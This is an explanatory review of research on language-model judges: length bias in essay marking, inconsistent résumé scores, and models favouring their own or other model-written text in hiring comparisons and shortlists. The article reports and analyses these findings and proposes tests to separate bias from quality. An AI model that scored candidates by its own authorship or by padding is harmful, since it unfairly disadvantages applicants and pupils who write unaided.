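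Compression can also account for most of the length errors in the school essays. Suppose a model's average mark rises in a straight line from 2.15 for essays that humans marked 1 to 4.00 for essays that humans marked 6. The human average for the longest fifth of essays was 4.07, and an essay at that mark would receive 3.29 from the model, which is 0.78 too low. The human average for the shortest fifth was 1.88, and an essay at that mark would receive 2.48, which is 0.60 too high. The actual errors were 0.78 too low and 0.52 too high. The straight line is an approximation, but it shows that a model could produce nearly all of this pattern without treating length differently from any other sign of a good essay.

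### Calibration and a 610-word essay

Rangel and Davalos corrected the marks with a small set of human-marked essays. They divided the 1,000 essays at random into a set for fitting the correction and a set for testing it, and repeated this 40 times for each size of fitting set. With 100 essays to fit on, one such correction worked as follows:

1. Average the marks of the three best models, giving m.
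2. Take the natural logarithm of the essay's word count, giving L.
3. Find the weights that best predict the human marks. Here they gave s = −6.91 + 0.57m + 1.39L.
4. Divide s into six bands with five cut-points, here 1.83, 2.52, 3.43, 4.08 and 5.03. The cut-points start where each band holds the same share of essays as the matching human mark, then move one at a time to raise kappa.
5. Give the essay 1 point plus 1 for each cut-point that s exceeds.

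In the worked example, all three models gave a 610-word essay a 3. The logarithm of 610 is 6.41, so s = −6.91 + 0.57 × 3 + 1.39 × 6.41 = 3.71. (Rangel and Davalos report 3.68, presumably because they used unrounded weights.) Since s exceeds three cut-points, the final mark is 4. The human mark was 5, so the correction closed half of the gap.

The same formula shows how much the word count affects the final mark. If all three models gave a 3 to an essay of 345 words, the median length, s would be 2.92 and the final mark 3. If they gave the same marks to an essay of 200 words, s would be 2.17 and the final mark 2. Doubling the length of any essay adds 0.96 to s if the models' marks stay the same, so a pupil who knew this could gain almost a whole mark by padding.

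| Method, with 100 human-marked essays | Kappa on the remaining essays |
|---|---|
| Best model, uncorrected | 0.575 |
| Best model, with cut-points | 0.538 |
| Three best models, with cut-points | 0.621 |
| Word count alone, with cut-points | 0.688 |
| Three best models and word count, with cut-points | 0.758 |

The combined method gave the right mark to 71% of the essays that people had marked 5 or 6, compared with 9% for the best uncorrected model. With only 25 human-marked essays, it still reached 0.716. It worked on most new essay topics. On car-free cities, however, it reached only 0.63, below the uncorrected model's 0.70, because the link between length and marks was different there. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length as a scoring feature in decisions with serious consequences. They suggest using it to check how much of a model's agreement with people word count alone could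 achieve.

### Padding or development

The weaker link between model marks and length can be read in two opposite ways. One is that human markers may be impressed by length itself, so a model that follows length less is closer to the rubric. Kucia and colleagues read the ASAP 2.0 result this way and credit Llama with avoiding a human tendency to confuse length with quality. The 2026 judges penalise filler in chatbot answers, which makes this reading plausible.

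A longer essay may contain more reasons, better examples and closer use of the sources, and a model that gives it a middling mark may have failed to recognise them. For 36 of the 1,000 essays, at least two-thirds of the models differed from the human mark by two points or more. The 24 essays they marked below the human mark had a median length of 674 words, about twice the median for the sample. The 12 they marked above it had a median of 236 words. Most of the 36 had a human mark of 5 or 6. If those marks were deserved, the models undervalued some of the best writing in the collection.

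Agreement with the human markers cannot show which of these readings is correct. After calibration, word count alone agreed with the markers better than any open-weight model did, although it does not measure the quality of an argument. A model with a low kappa may have ignored padding that the markers rewarded, or it may have missed a good argument.

The weaker correlation may not mean that the models treat length differently from human markers. The median correlation between the models' marks and the human marks was 0.53. If model marks followed length only as far as they followed the human marks, their correlation with length would be about 0.53 × 0.73 = 0.39, which is close to the observed 0.42. If the models gave less credit than people did for padding, the correlation should be lower than 0.39, although errors in the human marks could hide the difference. Random error does not explain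 the ELLIPSE result as easily, because there the model's marks followed length more closely than the human marks did.

Researchers could adapt the padding test from the stockroom example to school essays. They would add repeated sentences, as *BabelJudge* (2026) does with model output, and show each new human marker and model only one version of each essay. If people gave the padded versions higher marks and the models didn't, the human marks would contain a length bias that the models lack.

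Testing whether models miss development requires another version that adds a relevant new reason or example, with the same number of extra words as the padded version. If people raised their marks for it and the models hardly did, the models would be missing something that is part of the rubric.

In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) ran the padding half of this experiment on 545 short answers to a test of personal and professional skills. Students read about a difficult situation, such as two friends clashing over a group project, and wrote how they would handle it. GPT-5-series models picked out relevant features of each answer, and a statistical formula fitted to human ratings turned these features into a mark from 1 to 5.

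| Text added to the answer | Average length in words | Average mark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 |
| A sentence naming the skill under test | 62 | 3.09 |
| A summary of the situation | 96 | 3.12 |
| A stock sentence promising a respectful approach | 66 | 3.28 |
| A second copy of the whole answer | 107 | 2.82 |

Summarising the situation made answers 77% longer but left the average mark unchanged, while repeating the answer lowered the average mark. Walsh and Ivan contrast this with an earlier study of an older kind of automated scorer, in which the same repetition raised marks by 0.93 points on a six-point scale. The stock sentence raised marks slightly, but it also contains relevant information about how the student would behave.

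This is good evidence that a scoring system built on language models can resist padding. But Walsh and Ivan both work for the company that administers the test, and they tested only one system, on answers far shorter than a school essay. The fitted formula may also have contributed to the result, so a chatbot asked directly for a mark might behave differently.

### Résumés and interviews

Length seems to matter little when models assess résumés. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 4,100 model-written résumés, mainly to study demographic bias. When the models compared two résumés, the correlation between length and success averaged −0.020 and ranged from −0.198 for GPT-5.2 to +0.118 for Gemini 3 Pro. When they scored résumés one at a time, the correlation between length and score was negative for every model and averaged −0.109, which corresponds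 to about 1% of the variation in scores.

The résumés were not designed to test length. Versions for the same job differed only in a short section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, so the correlations are little guide to how a judge would compare a two-page résumé with a four-page one. The longer version had an average win rate of between 56% and 65% against the same résumé without that section, depending on the group and type of job, with ties counted as half a win. This is weak evidence of length bias because the section, though irrelevant to the job requirements, did describe the applicant, and a résumé without one may have looked incomplete.

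A finer scale brings a different problem, because it can give equally qualified applicants different scores. Tan and colleagues asked for scores from 1 to 100. For each job, all 41 versions described the same qualifications, so all should have tied for the top score. On average, a demographic group had a version with the top score in only about 30% of jobs. If an employer shortlists only the highest scorers, a difference of a point or two can exclude an equally qualified applicant.

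The evidence on length in interviews is indirect. In *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews*, De Baer, Doğruöz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B write interviews from real job histories. They then asked the same two models which of two interviews seemed less likely to be AI-generated, instructing them to ignore length. Longer interviews did very slightly worse, while interviews with longer individual turns did better.

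De Baer and colleagues conclude that the instruction to ignore length works, but they did not run the comparison without it. Length also differed between their methods of writing the interviews, and the judges strongly preferred one method, so any apparent effect of length may be due to other differences between the methods. The judges were also assessing how human a conversation seemed, rather than whether a candidate gave good answers.

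### Single marks, pairs and rubrics

The difference between essays and chatbot answers may arise because models usually mark essays one at a time but compare chatbot answers in pairs. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this with four open models. They rewrote the chatbot answer that a judge had ranked lower in a wordier style. The judge switched to the rewritten answer in 35.2% of cases in pairwise comparison, while the preferred answer changed in only 9.25% of cases with single marks. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites evidence that pairwise comparison also makes human judges more susceptible to wordiness, though single-item scoring is easier to fool with text written to deceive the judge.

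Part of this stability may come from single marks being coarse. If most answers get the same mark, a little extra wordiness seldom changes the result. In another test by Tripathi and colleagues, judges gave the same single mark to two answers that followed the instructions equally well in 85 to 93% of cases. When the same judges compared the two answers directly, they declared a tie in only 2 to 7% of cases.

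Pairwise comparison also has an advantage for essays, because a judge that only picks the better of two cannot crowd its marks into the middle of a scale. No More Marking sells assessments that use pairwise comparison, and its *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* reports that models agree with people on about 80% of pairs of pupils' work, while people agree with each other on about 85%. A school that switched to pairs to avoid compression would need to check for length and position bias.

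The scoring method cannot be the whole explanation. The models in the university study marked essays one at a time, yet their marks still tracked length more closely than examiners' marks did. The same was true of Llama on ELLIPSE. The résumé judges compared pairs and showed almost no preference for longer text.

Having a rubric is another possible explanation, because it gives the judge something to assess other than general appeal. But a clear criterion is not enough by itself. In one test by Tripathi and colleagues, judges told to ignore length and assess only whether answers followed formatting instructions still favoured wordier answers in pairwise comparison.

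Rubrics affect how models use the scale, but they don't always improve it. When Kucia and colleagues replaced a short prompt with the full rubric on ASAP 2.0, Llama's average error shrank from −0.39 to −0.05. The spread of its marks (standard deviation) rose from 0.72 to 0.91, close to the human 1.01. On ELLIPSE, where the model marked six traits, the full rubric worsened the average error from −0.66 to −0.83.

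The choice of model may matter more than the scoring method or the rubric. The judges in the experiment by Tripathi and colleagues date from 2024, and two of them are very small. The 2026 judges tested by Lukassen and colleagues also compared pairs of chatbot answers without a detailed rubric, and they penalised padding. The lower marks for repeated text in the skills test could therefore be due to newer judges' tendency to penalise padding carrying over to people's work. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give the same padded essays to the same models, singly and in pairs, with and without a rubric.

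## Preference for model-written text over a person's own words

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether nine models, most of them from 2024, prefer their own wording in a résumé to the applicant's. In the February 2026 revision, GPT-4o picked its own summary of an applicant over the one the applicant wrote about 91% of the time, even after an adjustment for writing quality. Part of that preference probably comes from extra facts in the model's summaries. A stricter comparison lowered the figure to about 74%.

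### Two summaries of the same person

Xu and colleagues used 2,245 résumés from LiveCareer, a résumé-building website. Job seekers in 24 occupations, from teachers to chefs, had written them before language models came into wide use. Each contains a summary, a short paragraph in which the applicant describes their strengths and goals. The experiment changed only this paragraph, because a model that rewrote the job history might have introduced errors of fact. It had four steps:

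1. Delete the applicant's summary and leave the rest of the résumé unchanged.
2. Have a model write a new summary of 30 to 80 words from the rest.
3. Show the same model both summaries, in random order and without the rest of the résumé.
4. Ask which candidate's résumé is stronger, and accept only "A" or "B" as an answer.

The judge received no job description and could not declare a tie.

The word limit was meant to keep length bias out of the result. It roughly matched the middle half of the human summaries, which ranged from 3 to 1,216 words, so about half of them were shorter or longer than the models were allowed to write. Lengths still differed within many pairs, so Xu and colleagues adjusted for word count afterwards.

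### Two measures of self-preference

The simpler measure, statistical parity, compares how often the judge chooses its own text with how often it chooses the other one. The vertical bar means "given that":

statistical parity gap = P(chosen | the judge wrote it) − P(chosen | someone else wrote it)

The judge always picks one of the two summaries, so if it picks its own with probability p, the gap between the two probabilities is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. The gap is 0 for a judge with no preference and 100 percentage points for one that always picks its own text. Eight of the nine models favoured their own summaries, with gaps from 26 to 98 points, which correspond to win rates from 63% to 99%.

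Readers can easily mistake such a gap for a win rate. In the abstract of an earlier version from October 2025, Xu and colleagues called their figures "self-preference rates" of 68 to 92 percent. Someone who reads a gap of 82 points as a win rate would think the human summary wins 18 times in 100, but it wins only 9 times. The later version describes a gap of 98 points as the judge being "98% more likely" to choose its own text. This is also misleading, because a gap of 98 points means the judge chooses its own text 99% of the time, which is 99 times as often as it chooses the competing text.

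Statistical parity cannot separate bias from quality, since a model may simply write better summaries. The second measure, equal opportunity, comes from research on fair classification and counts only summaries that deserve to win:

equal opportunity gap = P(chosen | the judge wrote it and it is better) − P(chosen | someone else wrote it and it is better)

Suppose human readers prefer the model's summary in 60 of 100 pairs and the applicant's in the other 40. The judge agrees with them in 57 of the 60 pairs (95%) but in only 10 of the 40 (25%). The equal opportunity gap is the difference between these rates, 70 percentage points. A judge that made mistakes at the same rate in both groups would have a gap of 0.

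Most of the published equal opportunity figures come from a regression, a statistical model that estimates how each feature of a summary affects its chance of winning. The features include word count, tone, use of pronouns and overlap with the rest of the résumé. After accounting for these, the regression gives a coefficient β for the judge having written the summary itself, which converts into a gap:

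gap = e^β / (1 + e^β) − 1 / (1 + e^β)

For GPT-4o, β is 2.305 and e^β is about 10, so the gap is 10/11 − 1/11, or 82 percentage points. The table shows the gaps calculated this way from the published coefficients for all nine judges. The last two columns cover cases where the model revised the applicant's summary instead of writing a new one.

| Judge | New summary: gap in points | New summary: win rate | Revised summary: gap in points | Revised summary: win rate |
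|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 91% | 49 | 74% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 79 | 89% | 69 | 84% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 78 | 89% | 47 | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 86% | 64 | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 | 84% | 54 | 77% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 67 | 83% | 63 | 82% |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 64% | 26 | 63% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 12 | 56% | 3 | 52% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | −1 | 49% | −6 | 47% |

### Extra facts in the model's version

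The new summaries often contain information that the applicant's own summary lacks. In one published sample, the applicant asks for a job in customer service and mentions a friendly attitude and a talent for solving network problems. GPT-4o's summary of the same résumé lists fluency in English and Twi, a degree from Ohio State University, and work as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook. A judge comparing skills and experience has good reason to prefer GPT-4o's summary, as it did with the longer stockroom answer.

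Xu and colleagues left out the rest of the résumé because it was identical for both versions. But an employer with the full résumé would already know about the degree and the languages, so the model's summary would add much less. The preference could be considerably weaker when the judge reads whole résumés.

The regression can only partly correct for this. Comparing two summaries of the same person controls for that person's qualifications and anything else the summaries share, but not for differences between the texts, and none of the measured features directly counts relevant facts. The raw gap of 98 points also means that the applicant's summary won only about 22 of 2,245 pairs, too few to show much about how good a human summary has to be to win.

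Human ratings are a more direct check on whether quality explains the preference. Xu and colleagues hired 18 people through the recruitment site Prolific and had each compare 30 pairs of summaries. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3-70B consistently chose their own summaries even when the raters judged the applicant's to be better. This suggests that quality does not explain the whole preference, but there were only 90 ratings for each pairing of sources. The raters could also open the original résumé, which the models could not, and a rater who had read it had less reason to reward a summary for mentioning the applicant's degree, for example.

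The study's best check had the models revise applicants' summaries while keeping every claim, adding no skills or achievements, and staying close to the original length. GPT-4o changed one summary's opening from "Dedicated, Driven, and Dynamic" to "A dedicated, driven, and dynamic professional" and made similarly small changes to the rest. With such revisions, GPT-4o's gap fell from 82 to 49 points, and the gaps of the six models with the strongest self-preference ranged from 47 to 69.

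Even these gaps may somewhat overstate the bias. The models were told to make the text clearer and more polished, so some revisions were presumably better. Xu and colleagues report no human ratings of them. A few revisions also broke the rules; for example, Llama 3.2-1B credited the same applicant with driving business growth, which the original did not mention. As a judge, however, that model slightly preferred the applicants' own summaries to its revisions.

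Employers also favoured assisted writing in an experiment on an online labour market, described by CIPD, a professional body for people who work in human resources. They hired applicants 8% more often if an algorithm had helped with their résumés. The researchers found no evidence that the help misled employers into hiring less qualified people, so preferring an assisted résumé is not always an error. The 8% is not comparable with the gaps above, because these employers chose among different people, while the models chose between two descriptions of one person.

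Self-preference carries over to résumés in these older models, which favor their own text just as GPT-4 favored its own news summaries over those written by people. The size of this bias in 2026 models is unknown, but there is little reason to assume it has disappeared, because the eight judges that Ansari and colleagues tested still ranked their own medical answers too high.

### Comparisons with other models' text

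GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3-70B also compared their own summaries with one another's, with much less consistent results. In the table, a positive gap means the judge favoured its own text. The two adjusted columns come from the regressions.

| Judge | Competing writer | Raw gap | Adjusted gap | Adjusted gap, revised summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | +28 | +12 | +23 |
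| DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.3-70B | +69 | +16 | +8 |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | −39 | −18 | −21 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3.3-70B | +45 | +5 | −25 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | GPT-4o | +2 | −3 | +33 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | DeepSeek-V3 | −7 | +2 | +6 |

Only DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own text in every comparison. Both it and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to GPT-4o's. If two judges rank the texts alike, their raw gaps should cancel out, by the logic Panickssery and colleagues applied to news summaries. The gaps of DeepSeek and GPT-4o add up to −11, so there is no sign of self-preference between them.

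The sum is +62 for DeepSeek and Llama and +47 for GPT-4o and Llama. These sums suggest self-preference, but Llama's choices split almost evenly, so it may have chosen at random. If it did, and the other model's summaries really were better, the sum would be positive without any bias.

The human ratings add little here. Based on these ratings, Llama has a self-preference of 12.9 points against GPT-4o, and the other two judges have no significant self-preference. The stated interval for Llama, 12.4 to 13.4, is implausibly narrow for 90 ratings, which would normally leave an uncertainty of ten points or more in each direction.

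A judge might therefore favour model-written text in general more than its own text in particular. Laurito, Davis and colleagues report this broader preference in the 2025 *PNAS* version of *AI-AI Bias*. The models they tested chose between products, academic papers or films, and tended to pick those described by a model over those described by a person. In hiring, a general preference would mean that applicants had less need to guess which model the employer uses, but it would put people who write unaided at a disadvantage almost everywhere. Researchers disagree about whether such preferences come from models recognising their own text, from features of the writing or from its quality.

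### From pairs to a shortlist

In all these comparisons, both summaries described the same person. To see what happens when different people compete, Xu and colleagues simulated a shortlist. In each run they drew five applicants from one occupation and entered each of them twice, once with their own summary and once with one the judge had written. The judge then shortlisted four of the ten summaries. They did 30 runs for each pairing of the 24 occupations and three judges, or 2,160 in all.

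If the judge had no preference, an average of two of the four shortlist places would go to applicants with human-written summaries. On average across GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3-70B, applicants whose summaries were written by the judging model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than those with human-written summaries, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in business occupations such as sales and accounting and smallest in fields such as agriculture and the automobile trade.

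The size of this advantage is unclear, because Xu and colleagues give no formula for it and use "more likely" elsewhere for a gap in percentage points. If the 60% is a ratio (1.6 to 1), the judge's summaries took about 2.5 of the four places. If it is the gap between the two shares of the shortlist, they took 3.2. Either way, applicants' own summaries did better than they had against the judge's version of the same person, presumably because some people's experience was strong enough to outweigh the wording.

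The simulation also makes some assumptions that favour a large effect. Half of the summaries come from the model that does the judging, while real applicants use various models or none. As before, the judge sees no full résumés, and the new summaries contain extra facts. Xu and colleagues also warn that if applicants learn which style wins, the dominant model's style could take over in the longer term, and people without access to that model would fall further behind.

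### An instruction and a vote

Xu and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the bias on the new summaries. First, they instructed the judge to look only at the quality of the content and not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written it. Second, they took a majority vote among the original judge and two small models, Llama 3.2-1B and Llama 3.2-3B, which had shown little preference for their own summaries. The last column of the table gives the gap expected if a coin toss replaced each small model's vote.

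| Judge | Gap without repair | With the instruction | With the vote | Expected with two coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 | 41 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 79 | 30 | 23 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 | 36 |

The instruction worked well for Llama and poorly for DeepSeek. With it, GPT-4o still chose its own summary about 80% of the time. The instruction is clearly not enough, but it is easy to add, so an employer has little reason to leave it out.

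The vote looks better, but most of its success could come from randomness. If the other two judges voted by coin toss, they would both disagree with the main judge, and so overrule it, a quarter of the time. If the main judge picks its own text with probability p, the panel would pick that text with probability 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p). The panel's gap would therefore be exactly half the main judge's gap, whatever its size.

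The observed gaps were below half, so two independent coin tosses do not fully explain them. The small models may have leaned towards the human summaries. Their published gaps cover only summaries they wrote themselves, not those by GPT-4o or DeepSeek.

The other judges may instead have shared an irrelevant habit, such as choosing whichever summary came first. They would then agree with each other more often than chance and overrule the main judge more often. If they agreed in a share q of pairs for reasons unrelated to who wrote the text, the remaining gap would be (1 − q) times the original. Such agreement in 60% to 71% of pairs would reproduce all three results. This calculation is rough because the published gaps include the adjustment for writing quality.

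Random votes are as likely to overturn a good decision by the judge as a biased one. If a judge picks the better of two applicants 90% of the time, a majority vote between it and two coin tosses would do so only 70% of the time. The published results show only that the gap shrank, which could mean that the panel was fairer or that it was less accurate. Researchers could find out by giving the panel pairs of different applicants who all wrote their own summaries, and comparing its choices with those of experienced recruiters. If the panel agreed with the recruiters less often than the main judge did alone, the small models would be adding noise. Replacing the small models with coin tosses would show whether they contribute anything.

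A gap of zero may also be the wrong target for these summaries. If judges prefer the model-written summaries partly because they include useful facts that the applicant left out, a repair that removed the whole preference would penalise the more informative text. The revised summaries would test both repairs better.

### Two recruitment platforms

Xu and colleagues wrote their own prompts for the models, while employers usually buy finished software. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* (2026) describes a test of two such products, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026. The campaign group signed up for free trials as an employer and posted ten identical adverts for a legal officer and ten for a technologist.

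Two members of staff then applied, one for each role. According to Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026), each had a CV they had written themselves, with little more than education and work experience, and one from ChatGPT. For the second, they gave ChatGPT a list of their previous jobs and the full advert. The test with standard settings had three rounds on each platform:

1. Ten copies of each staff member's own CV went to the ten adverts for the role, one per advert.
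2. All ten copies then went to a single advert.
3. The first round was repeated with the ChatGPT versions.

That makes 60 applications per platform. Both platforms gave identical CVs different scores and systematically scored the ChatGPT versions higher, even though these left out the names of employers and universities, which the staff members' own CVs included. On Talenteria, the testers set up automatic sorting to reject applications scoring below 6 out of 10, send those from 6 to 9 to interview, and mark those above 9 for an offer. Identical CVs there received scores so different that one copy could have led to an interview and another to a rejection.

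Talenteria (2026) denied that its software specifically favours AI-written CVs. It said that a CV closely tailored to an advert may seem to fit better because it shares more of the advert's terms. This is plausible, and the test cannot rule it out, because ChatGPT had seen the advert and the staff members' own CVs were deliberately plain. To help separate the two explanations, a further test could include a CV that the applicant tailors to the advert without a chatbot and one that ChatGPT writes without seeing the advert. If only the tailored CVs scored higher, the matching terms would be the likely cause.

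The copies also came from only two people. Scoring the same CV ten times helps to show that a difference between versions is more than chance, but not that it would hold for other applicants. The test adds to the work of Xu and colleagues with evidence from commercial products that give each CV a score, so the preference for ChatGPT's version did not depend on forcing a choice between two texts.

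Talenteria also said that its product had moved since the test from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation of models to the GPT-5 family. Its scoring used to rely by default on broad criteria such as skills and education, and now uses specific requirements from each job advert. Recruiters can also replace the software's score with their own. Privacy International tested the older version, so its results can't show whether the preference has gone. Manatal's website described its AI features as a beta version at the time.

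Talenteria acknowledged that scores can vary somewhat and pointed out that human reviewers also weigh the same CV differently. But an employer that buys scoring software to apply one standard to everyone has reason to expect identical CVs to get nearly identical scores.

Kinsky (2026), in *HackerRank open sourced its ATS*, ran one résumé 100 times through open-source screening software from HackerRank, a company that sells programming tests to employers, and got scores from 66 to 99. The program calls a language model six times to extract information such as education and work history, adds details of the applicant's public code, and then uses the model to grade the applicant. The scores varied this much even though Kinsky ran the model, the very small gemma3:4b, at a temperature of 0.1, which should keep its answers fairly stable. Extraction errors may be part of the reason, because a job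 that the program misses cannot count towards the grade.

With a pass mark of 85, Kinsky's résumé would have failed 65% of the time. If the runs were independent, an applicant who could submit it three times would have a 73% chance of passing at least once, compared with 35% for one who submitted it once. Averaging several scores for every applicant would reduce the role of luck but not a preference for ChatGPT's wording, because that preference pushes every score in the same direction.

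## Why models prefer some texts: recognition, writing features or quality

A model may prefer a text because it recognises its own writing, because it rewards features that the text happens to have, or because the text is better. In a large November 2026 test on cover letters, measurable features accounted for most of the preference for some models' letters over others'. That test included no letters written by people, so it only partly explains why the judges in Xu and colleagues' study preferred model-written summaries to applicants' own.

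### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Text the judge should favour | What should remove the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Only its own | Disguising who wrote it |
| Features | Any text with the features it rewards | Giving the competing text the same features |
| Quality | Text that careful readers also prefer | Comparing texts of equal quality |

Panickssery and colleagues leaned towards recognition as the explanation, because models that were better at identifying their own summaries also preferred them more strongly. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews several explanations, including that judges prefer text they find easy to predict. A model usually finds its own text easy to predict, so it could favour that text without recognising it.

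More than one explanation can be true. Clear sentences, for instance, are both a measurable feature and part of good writing. To separate bias from quality, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts an independent reference score from the score a judge gives its own answer. Cover letters have no such reference score, but researchers can keep the applicant the same and change only the model that writes the letter.

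### Eleven writers and nine judges

Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, did this with ten job adverts and 50 real CVs for each. Eleven models each wrote a letter for all 500 candidates, with a target of 350 to 400 words. Nine of the models then scored every candidate from 1 to 10, based on the CV alone, the letter alone, or both. They made each judgment four times, for a total of 414,000 scores. The other two models, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, only wrote letters, and are small enough for an applicant to run on a laptop for free.

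The preference gap is a judge's average score for one writer's letters minus its average for all eleven writers. Every model wrote for every candidate, so no writer had better candidates than another. When the judges saw only the letters, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average gap, at +0.45, and Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest, at −0.53. The judges broadly agreed on which models wrote better letters (an average rank correlation of 0.63).

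Adding the CV cut the largest gap to +0.12, for both Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. GPT-4o-mini's gap went from +0.44 to −0.05. The judges' agreement about writers fell to 0.27, but they still agreed closely about the candidates, with a correlation of 0.91. A letter makes almost anyone look suitable, and the weaker half of candidates averaged 4.2 on letters alone but 2.0 on CVs alone. A judge that also sees the CV relies less on the letter, which makes it more likely that the preference Xu and colleagues found would be weaker with whole résumés.

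Some self-preference remained with the CV present. DeepSeek V4 Flash had a gap of +0.22 for its own letters, GPT-5-mini +0.19 and Gemini 3.5 Flash +0.14. But other judges also rated these letters highly. If the published averages cover all nine judges, DeepSeek V4 Flash rated its own letters about 0.14 higher than the other eight judges did, GPT-5-mini about 0.08 higher and Gemini 3.5 Flash about 0.02 higher. Almost all of Gemini 3.5 Flash's apparent self-preference would then be a preference that the other judges share.

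Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially no preference for its own letters by this measure (a gap of −0.001). But other judges placed its letters slightly below average, with a win rate of 47%, so Haiku may still have rated its own writing a little more highly than they did.

### The features behind the scores

To find out what the judges were rewarding, Pagan and colleagues measured 19 features of each letter, including its length, readability, emotional tone and similarity in meaning to the job advert. They then fitted a ridge regression for each judge. This method gives every feature a weight and keeps the weights small, so that overlapping features don't produce erratic results. A feature's contribution to a writer's score is:

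contribution = the judge's weight for the feature × how far the writer is from average on it, in standard deviations

Similarity to the advert had the largest average weight, at 0.83, followed by readability at about 0.30. GPT-4o-mini's letters were 0.59 standard deviations above average in similarity, so this feature alone should add about 0.83 × 0.59 = 0.49 to their score, slightly more than their actual gap of +0.44. All 19 features together predict a gap of +0.33 for GPT-4o-mini, about three-quarters of the actual gap, and −0.45 for Llama-3.1-8B, about 85% of its actual gap of −0.53.

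A second analysis compared how well the measured features and the writer's name predicted scores. When judges saw both the CV and the letter, the job, the judge's score for the CV alone and the judge's general strictness explained 90.6% of the variation in scores. Adding the writer's name raised this to 91.1%, and adding the measured features instead raised it to 91.0%. Pagan and colleagues conclude that there is little sign of an unmeasured "fingerprint" that judges react to. This is plausible, but the name and the features could explain different parts of the variation even though the increases are similar. A stricter test would be to add the writer's name after the features and check whether the prediction still improves.

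The weights are also evidence against the idea that judges simply reward their own habits. GPT-4o-mini's letters followed the adverts most closely, but when it judged letters alone, it gave this feature less weight than any other model did.

Similarity to the advert may be a sign of quality. A letter that addresses the employer's requirements is better than one that ignores them, but a letter can also score highly by repeating the advert's wording. All eleven models wrote letters that were closer to the advert, relative to the CV, when the candidate was a weaker match. The feature judges rewarded most was therefore one that models used to make up for missing experience. The judges' preference for similarity also fits Talenteria's explanation that a tailored CV scores higher because it shares the advert's terms.

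A regression can't prove that changing a feature would change the score. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), Vasu, Joshi and colleagues tested this directly on 504 papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper twice, once in a more confident style and once in a more cautious one, with instructions to preserve the scientific content. Models acting as reviewers gave the confident versions higher scores. The same model wrote both versions, so recognition of the author can't explain the difference.

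But the cautious versions differed more from the original papers than the confident versions did. The original papers had 1.5 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the cautious versions 13.6. The reviewers may have penalised unusually heavy hedging more than they rewarded confidence. Heavy hedging can also make a finding sound weaker, even when the reported numbers are the same.

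### Strong candidates who lose their place

A small preference matters most to candidates near the cut-off. Pagan and colleagues estimated how many strong candidates could lose their place because of the model that wrote their letter:

1. A judge ranks the 50 candidates for a job by their CVs alone, and the top 25 count as strong.
2. All the strong candidates get letters from one model, and all the weaker ones get letters from another.
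3. The judge scores everyone again using both documents. A weaker candidate can overtake a strong one only with a higher score, because ties go to the strong candidate.
4. The researchers calculate the share of strong candidates who drop out of the top 25. They then subtract the share who drop out when everyone uses the strong candidates' model.

The subtraction matters because scores vary and many candidates are close together, so some strong candidates lose their place even when everyone uses the same writer. On average, this happened to 8.2% of them, or about 2 in 25. In the worst pairing, where Llama-3.1-8B wrote for the strong candidates and DeepSeek V3.2 for the weaker ones, a further 7.3%, or 1.8 in 25, lost their place. That makes nearly 4 in 25 in total, about half of them because of the choice of writer.

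This is the worst of 110 possible pairings, and no real applicant pool would divide so neatly. The effect would be smaller if both models were equally common among strong and weak candidates. Individual judges also differed from the average. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the worst pairings displaced 3.2 more strong candidates in 25 than normal.

Employers can reduce the problem by choosing a different judge, provided they test it on the documents it will be given. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the judge most influenced by the choice of writer when given only letters, but the least influenced when also given the CV. DeepSeek V3.2 became more biased when the CV was added, and was then the most biased of the nine judges.

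The study's design limits what it can show about actual hiring in two ways. The researchers matched CVs to jobs by comparing the texts numerically, so none of these people had applied for the job they were matched with. The two free models were also the smallest, so their low scores may reflect weaker writing. Whatever the reason for the low scores, an applicant who can't afford a better model is at a disadvantage.

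### Recognition without any wording

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed wording from the comparison. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, repeatedly chose 20 story elements, such as events and characters, from a fixed list of 200. A simple program could still identify the model behind a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The models then scored all the selections from 1 to 7 without being told who had made them.

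Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than the other selections. GPT-5.5, for instance, scored its own 0.86 points higher. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. That figure excludes two judges that gave nearly everything the same few scores. Including them raised it to 0.18, but the effect was not significant, even with all ten judges, in a statistical model that let self-preference vary between judges.

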